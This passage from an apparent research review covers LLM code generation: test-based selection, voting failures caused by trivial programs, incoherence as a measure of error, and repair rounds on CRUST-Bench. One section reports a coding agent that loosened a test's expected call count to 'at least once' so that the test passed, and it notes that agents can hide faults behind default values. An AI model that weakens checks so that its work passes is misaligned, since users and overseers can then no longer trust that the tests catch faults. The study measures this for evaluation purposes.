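Newer results from Iyengar seem to show the opposite trend. On HumanEval, the chance that a wrong program passed the original tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' finding, but the rates have different denominators. Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that were accepted, while the ceiling depends on the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

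Both can be true at once. The table combines Iyengar's two rates with made-up accuracies of 5% and 90%.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that are wrong | 95% | 10% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
| Samples that are wrong and pass | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Accepted programs that are wrong | 22% | 3% |

The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, perhaps because they are closer to a correct solution, but it makes far fewer of them. The weak model's mistakes may include more stubs and broken code, which most tests reject.

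#### Better tests and stricter verifiers

Adding tests can raise the ceiling considerably. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), models generated extra tests for 257 programming problems, and the average share of wrong programs that passed fell from 8.27% to 2.11%. If 5% of a model's samples on a task were correct, that change would raise the ceiling, which is the share of passing samples that are correct, from 39% to 71%.

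Extra tests can't let more wrong programs through, but they can reject correct ones if the expected answers are wrong. Brown and colleagues saw this in CodeContests, where the tests rejected at least one supposedly correct solution for 35 of 122 problems. Some of these problems had several valid answers, but the tests accepted only one.

Rejecting correct programs does the most harm when there are few samples. Iyengar examined a coding agent and a second model that checked its fixes. With one attempt per issue, submitting every fix solved 32.5% of issues. Submitting only the fixes that the checker rated at least 50% likely to be right solved 25.1%, because the agent could not try again after the checker rejected a good fix. The best policy was to use no checker with one attempt, a lenient one with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

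### Why choosing by agreement can fail

A system without reliable tests needs another way to choose among its samples. Chen and colleagues evaluated one such method with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to choose a sample, but only 44.5% when the system chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token.

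Another approach is to run all the programs on the same inputs and choose one from the largest group with identical outputs. *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* (2024) describes the use of this method in AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. The method doesn't require knowing the right answers. It relies on the assumption that, in the words of *UCoder* (2025), "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse".

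Trivial programs break that assumption, because many samples can return the same constant. Here are ten possible samples for the task of finding the second-largest distinct value:

| Samples | Function body | `[3, 1, 2]` | `[5, 5, 4]` | `[-1, -4, -2]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Correct solution | 2 | 4 | -2 |
| 4 | `return 0` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | `return sorted(xs)[-2]` | 2 | 5 | -2 |
| 1 | `return set(xs)[-2]` | error | error | error |

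The largest group returns 0, so the system chooses a trivial program. If the proportions stayed the same, drawing more samples would make this outcome more certain.

The hard task from the earlier example is worse, because only 1% of its samples are correct and 79% are trivial. The chance that 100 samples include a correct program is 63%, but if the trivial programs all return the same constant, selecting by agreement will almost always give that constant instead.

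Brown and colleagues found a similar gap on mathematics problems. As the number of samples rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried voting and scoring methods for choosing among the samples, and the share of problems answered correctly rose from 40.50% to 41.41% with the method that improved most.

#### Variations on the vote

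*Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) gives credit for partial agreement by choosing the program that agrees most with all the others. Suppose a program in the example gets one point for each output it shares with another sample. Each correct program gets 6 points from the other two correct ones and 4 from the two that don't remove duplicates, for a total of 10. Each `return 0` gets 9, so a correct program wins. But if the sample with the type error were a fifth `return 0`, all five would get 12 points and one of them would win.

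*Semantic Voting* (2026) gives priority to groups in which every program runs without errors, then selects the shortest program in the largest group. This filters out many type errors but not `return 0`, which never crashes. Selecting the shortest program can also favor placeholders. If the inputs were only `[7, 7]` and `[]`, the correct solution and `pass` would both return `None` and fall into the same group, and the system would select `pass` because it is shorter.

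Using more inputs helps separate wrong programs that agree by chance, but it doesn't help when most samples return the same constant. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoSPlay* that wrong programs become exponentially less likely to match each other as the number of random inputs grows. If a wrong program has an independent 50% chance of returning 0 on each input, it has about a 0.1% chance of returning 0 on all ten of ten inputs, while `return 0` is certain to do so for any number of inputs.

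Hu and colleagues use agreement only to break ties between the programs that pass the most tests, so a program that always returns the same value would first have to be among them. The model writes the tests itself, and they can be wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of correct tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3% as the system revised both the tests and the programs.

A system can also decline to answer when agreement is low. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) describes a system that returns a program only if the largest group contains a minimum share of the samples. With a 50% threshold, it would return nothing in the ten-sample example, where the largest group has 40% of the samples, but it would return the constant on the hard task.

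Agreement among samples still works well when a model can usually do the task. *SpecLens* (2026) grouped Verilog programs from o3-mini by their behaviour. Only 2.73% of rounds had more than two groups and no correct program in the two largest.

#### Agreement as a measure of error

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, prove what disagreement can show. They define a model's *incoherence* on a task as the probability that two of its samples give different outputs on a random input. Its *error* is the probability that one sample gives a wrong output. If two samples disagree, at least one must be wrong, so:

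incoherence ≤ 2 × error

If each input has only one correct output, disagreement between samples therefore proves that the model makes mistakes on the task. But samples that always agree, giving an incoherence of 0, can have any error rate. The table shows this for a model whose samples are either correct or `return 0`, on inputs whose correct answer is never 0.

| Samples that are `return 0` | Error | Incoherence |
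|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 32% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Beyond 50%, the model's samples agree more as the model gets worse. A model that answered every task with `return 0` would get the same perfect incoherence score as one that solved every task.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, with ten samples per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Incoherence (disagreement between samples) detected an average of 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. On tasks with no disagreement, the average error was 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. The study doesn't show how many of the missed errors came from trivial programs, and some could have come from several samples misreading the task in the same way.

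Drawing more samples raised the detection rate, but with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, the rate was 40% with two samples, 72% with ten and 81% with 50. A higher temperature also helped by making the samples more varied. Neither change would help if nearly every sample returned the same constant.

The 16 models ranked in nearly the same order by incoherence as by correctness, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. That makes incoherence useful for comparing models that usually attempt the task. For models that often write programs that return constants, if the correct answers are known to vary, a system should first remove programs that give the same output on every input. A single example with a known nonzero answer would be enough to reject `return 0` before the vote.

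## Do repair rounds remove these defects?

Repair rounds remove many type errors but are much less effective at filling in missing code. In each round, the model gets its last program back, with compiler messages or failed tests, and writes a new version. Unlike independent samples, which start from the same prompt, a repair round starts from a specific faulty program. A useful message can improve the next attempt, but a bad plan can carry over from round to round.

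The faults a model can act on depend on the message it receives. The table shows the feedback a model writing Rust would receive for four kinds of fault.

| Fault | Compiler message | Test message |
|---|---|---|
| Type error | The line and the two types that don't match | None, because the program can't run |
| Call to a function that doesn't exist | The missing name | None, because the program can't run |
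| `unimplemented!()` as a function body | None | "Not implemented", if a test calls the function |
| Constant return of the right type | None | A wrong value, if a test expects a different one |

If a system stops as soon as the program compiles, the model never gets a message about the last two.

### CRUST-Bench

In *CRUST-Bench*, Khatry, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite 100 C projects from GitHub in safe Rust, which excludes code that switches off Rust's memory checks. The projects average 958 lines, and the largest has 25,436. For each project, the researchers wrote a Rust interface with the data types and every function's signature. They made each function body `unimplemented!()` so that the interface and its tests would compile before the code was written. A translation succeeds only if it follows the interface, compiles and passes all the tests.

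Each model wrote one translation and then had three repair rounds. Where the model allowed it, the researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The table shows the percentage of projects with each kind of error before and after repair. Borrowing errors are violations of Rust's ownership and lifetime rules.

| Model | Type mismatch | Borrowing error | Unimplemented code |
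|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 30 → 8 | 42 → 9 | 14 → 11 |
| o1-mini | 46 → 21 | 34 → 13 | 28 → 29 |
| GPT-4o | 48 → 12 | 35 → 20 | 20 → 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 → 4 | 18 → 4 | 44 → 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 → 22 | 27 → 6 | 37 → 55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 → 18 | 24 → 13 | 33 → 35 |
| Virtuoso | 60 → 38 | 26 → 23 | 45 → 50 |
| QwQ-2 32B | 9 → 13 | 2 → 2 | 94 → 92 |
| Average | 34 → 17 | 26 → 11 | 39 → 43 |

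Type mismatches halved on average, and borrowing errors fell by more than half. Unimplemented code became slightly more common, with increases for six of the eight models. This category covers missing functions, code that breaks off, comments in place of code, and leftover `unimplemented!()` bodies.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. Patel and colleagues' newer agents, for example, usually restored missing function bodies well enough to pass the tests. The figures are also per project, not per function, and a project has about 31 interface functions on average.

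Khatry and colleagues tried two kinds of repair. Compiler repair gives the model only compiler messages, while test repair also gives it the failed tests. The next table shows how many of the 100 projects compiled and how many passed.

| Model | First attempt: compiled / passed | Compiler repair: compiled / passed | Test repair: compiled / passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 32 / 15 | 69 / 28 | 54 / 37 |
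| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26 / 13 | 54 / 23 | 49 / 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 / 11 | 49 / 21 | 38 / 24 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 7 | 52 / 18 | 42 / 22 |

With compiler repair, 37 more of o1's projects compiled, but only 13 more passed their tests. With test repair, more projects passed but fewer compiled. Khatry and colleagues attribute the drop in compilation to bolder changes that introduced new type and borrowing errors.

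The paper doesn't state which kind of repair the error table describes. If it was compiler repair, at least four of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's projects must have compiled with code missing, since 55 had unimplemented code and 49 compiled.

### Why did the missing code survive?

Khatry and colleagues mainly blame token limits. Their repair prompt makes this worse by requiring the model to print every file in full, not just the changes. A file that was too long for the first reply will usually be too long for the next three. The model must also reason about each error, which can leave less room for code. Token limits explain the persistent gaps better than they explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 37% to 55%. The paper doesn't report how many replies reached the limit, so it's unclear how much the limit matters.

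Another possibility is that repair exposed unimplemented code that earlier errors had hidden. The same effect should show up in borrowing errors, because Rust checks borrowing in a function only after its types are correct. Yet borrowing errors fell for seven models and stayed level for the eighth. Repair may have exposed some cases of unimplemented code, but even among borrowing errors, where this effect should have been clearest, it did not expose more errors than it fixed.

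Claude 3.5 Sonnet might also have removed borrowing errors by deleting code it couldn't fix, but deletion can't explain most of the models' repairs. Removing a function's body removes every borrowing error inside it, so the models that lost the most borrowing errors should have gained the most unimplemented code. The results don't follow that pattern. Borrowing errors fell by 21 percentage points for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, but unimplemented code rose by 18 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 1 point for o1-mini. For o1, borrowing errors and unimplemented code both fell.

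A simpler reason may be that the repair prompts, as printed in the paper, include the Rust code and the errors but not the original C. The model could fix a type mismatch from the Rust alone, but unless it could still see the earlier conversation, it would have had to guess what a missing function did. Khatry and colleagues make the related point that models are better at editing code than at writing new logic during repair.

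Three rounds may also be too few when each fix leads to another error. In a project called impcheck, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the file that defines a hash table, and the repairs went like this:

1. The model added the hash functions but left out a trait that the table needed.
2. It added the trait, and the compiler reported a missing method called `capacity`.
3. It added the method, which broke the borrowing rules.

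Each round made progress, but the project still didn't compile. Khatry and colleagues generally saw little improvement after three rounds, so a higher limit would not have fixed many projects.

### When the error goes but the program still fails

Nogueira and colleagues report much lower correction rates for models given up to two rounds of feedback on programming-contest problems. They count an error as fixed only if the new program passes every test. If the error is gone but a test still fails, they call it partially fixed.

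| Compilation error | Still there | Gone, but tests fail | All tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type mismatch | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Ownership or lifetime error | 33.6% | 53.5% | 12.9% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| Trait or type-bound error | 18.1% | 69.0% | 13.0% |
| Undeclared function | 13.7% | 78.4% | 7.9% |

Type mismatches halved on CRUST-Bench, and two thirds disappeared in the other study (58.5% plus 7.8%). The 7.8% alone is not comparable with the CRUST-Bench result because it leaves out most of the errors that disappeared. In both studies, trait errors were easier to remove than type mismatches. On CRUST-Bench, the average share of projects with a trait error fell from 19% to 5%.

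Nogueira and colleagues attribute the differences in the last column to the size of the repair. Adding an import takes one line, whereas fixing a type mismatch may require changes wherever the program uses the value. This explanation is reasonable, but the figures in that column also depend on the rest of the program. Even after a one-line import fix, the program usually failed its tests, so it must have had other faults.

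Crashes were harder to repair. For the eight kinds of crash in their results, 3.6% to 9.9% of cases ended with a program that passed every test, and 62.5% to 75.3% were "not fixed". The second range isn't comparable with the "still there" column because, for crashes, "not fixed" includes new programs that crash for a different reason or no longer compile.

The study can't show how feedback affects stubs. It has a category for functions with empty bodies, but these were too rare to appear in the results, and a stub that compiles and doesn't crash would not be in the collection at all. Feedback did help overall. In *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), which supplied most of the data, two rounds of feedback consistently produced more correct programs, while adding a worked example to the prompt made little difference.

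#### Short translations from C to Rust

Repair works better on short programs. Farrukh and colleagues allowed up to five rounds of compiler feedback for translations of contest programs. If a program still didn't compile, the system gave the model notes on the eight most common errors, with examples of wrong and corrected code. GPT-4o got 522 of its 558 failed translations to compile (93.5%), and Llama 3 got 1,096 of 1,884 (58.1%).

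Only 43.4% of GPT-4o's repaired translations and 14.1% of Llama 3's passed the tests. Among the GPT-4o translations that compiled at the first attempt, about 68% passed. Farrukh and colleagues suggest that models stop accounting for the original program's purpose while they fix errors. The programs that failed to compile may also have been harder to translate.

Further rounds that gave GPT-4o the failed tests raised its overall success rate from 54% to 80%. Programs that passed as soon as they compiled account for only about 9 of those 26 percentage points, so most of the gain probably came from the test feedback.

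### Agents that weaken the check

One of the weakened checks in *Executable but Unfaithful* comes from a test for Zipkin, a tool for tracing requests through a system. The reference test requires exactly two calls to a function that looks up a database version. Claude Code, a coding agent running DeepSeek as its model, first wrote a check for one call, and the test failed. It then changed the check to "at least once". The test passed, but it would also pass if the program made three calls.

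The agent was supposed to write this check, so it wasn't tampering with someone else's test. Changing the expected number to two would have kept the check strict, but the feedback gave the agent no reason to prefer that change, because both changes make the test pass.

To measure the damage, the researchers planted faults in the code under test, such as a repeated or missing call. They kept only faults that the checks in the reference tests caught. The table compares the tests DeepSeek wrote in a single answer with those it wrote inside an agent. The second column of figures counts only faults in code for which the model had produced passing tests.

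| | Tests that pass | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Java, DeepSeek alone | 44.1% | 68.9% |
| Java, three agents | 71.2% to 88.7% | 60.0% to 70.7% |
| Python, DeepSeek alone | 86.5% | 97.5% |
| Python, three agents | 79.2% to 96.0% | 69.9% to 89.8% |

In Java, the agents produced many more passing tests than DeepSeek alone but caught a similar or smaller share of faults. Selection may explain part of this, since the agents' passing tests probably include harder cases that DeepSeek alone never got running. In Python, all three agents caught fewer faults than DeepSeek alone. Selection is a weaker explanation there, because most tests from DeepSeek alone already passed.

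More time made more tests pass but didn't restore the checks. Increasing the limit from one minute to ten raised the average share of passing tests from 10.5% to 92.4% in Java and from 5.5% to 91.4% in Python. Between five and ten minutes, the checks became no more similar to those in the reference tests.

These results concern tests, but an agent can also hide faults in ordinary code, for example by replacing a crash with a default value. Repair removes some of the faults that the feedback reveals, but it can hide others from that feedback. Running tests that the agent has never seen after the last round is a useful precaution.

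### Repair or fresh samples?

A repair round uses a model call that could have produced a fresh sample, so a fair comparison gives repair and fresh sampling the same budget. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama. With equal budgets, repair often had only a modest advantage and sometimes had none. The models were poor at explaining their own errors, and repair worked better when a stronger model wrote the explanation.

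CRUST-Bench doesn't settle whether repair rounds remove these defects. With three rounds of test repair, o1 went from passing 15 of the 100 projects to passing 37, using up to four calls per project. If every project had the same 15% chance of success, four independent samples per project would solve about 48 (1 − 0.85⁴). The true number would be lower because some projects are much harder than others, but the paper doesn't report it.

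Khatry and colleagues ran a small trial on ten projects with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, allowing six calls per project. The models either wrote one program and repaired it up to five times, or wrote three programs and repaired each once. Repairing a single program worked better for both models. They suggest that the compiler may not report every error at once and that fixes can create new errors, so one repair is often not enough.

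The trial used a temperature of 0 for the single program and 0.8 for the three samples. Khatry and colleagues found elsewhere that higher temperatures made these translations significantly worse, so temperature may account for some of the difference. They also didn't test six fresh samples without repair.

SWE-agent, an agent that edits files and runs the compiler and tests itself, also tried to repair Claude 3.7 Sonnet's translations. Of these, 14 passed with a budget of $1 per project, 32 with $2 and 21 with $4. A larger budget shouldn't make the agent worse, so results probably vary a lot between runs, and it may be partly luck that the $2 run matched the 32 from test repair.

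#### Keeping a record of earlier attempts

In *A-PROS*, Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 367 programming-contest problems, with a second model explaining each failure. GPT-5 solved 39 problems at the first attempt and 85 to 90 after three repair rounds, depending on the second model. GPT-4's total rose from 15 to between 31 and 38.

On 47 of the problems, Tabassum and colleagues also tested whether the models should see the record of earlier attempts. With the record, the models solved four to five more problems (8.5 to 10.6 percentage points) and repeated the same failure about a third as often. The sample is small, and the difference for GPT-5 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.063). Tabassum and colleagues conclude that the record matters more than repeated sampling, but they compared it with repair without the record, not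 with fresh samples.

Keeping the record uses more tokens. Suppose the task takes 10,000 tokens to describe, each program takes 5,000 and each set of error messages takes 1,000. The table compares three ways to use four calls.

| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Four fresh samples | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| One sample and three repairs, with the full record | 76,000 | 20,000 |
| One sample and three repairs, with only the latest program and errors | 28,000 | 20,000 |

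The last method uses the fewest tokens, but it leaves out the task description, which the model needs to write a missing function. An agent that edits only the faulty lines writes far fewer tokens than the number used in the table. The model can generate fresh samples all at the same time, but it can only start a repair after the previous one finishes.

Whether the next model call should repair the current program or write a new one depends on which is more likely to succeed. Repair is the better choice when the program is nearly complete and the compiler can locate the error, as with the Lean proofs that Ospanov and colleagues' system repaired.

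A fresh sample is more likely to work than a repair round when the program uses the wrong method or consists mostly of stubs, because there is little to repair. If every sample is missing the same function, it is better to request that function separately and supply the original code it should be based on.
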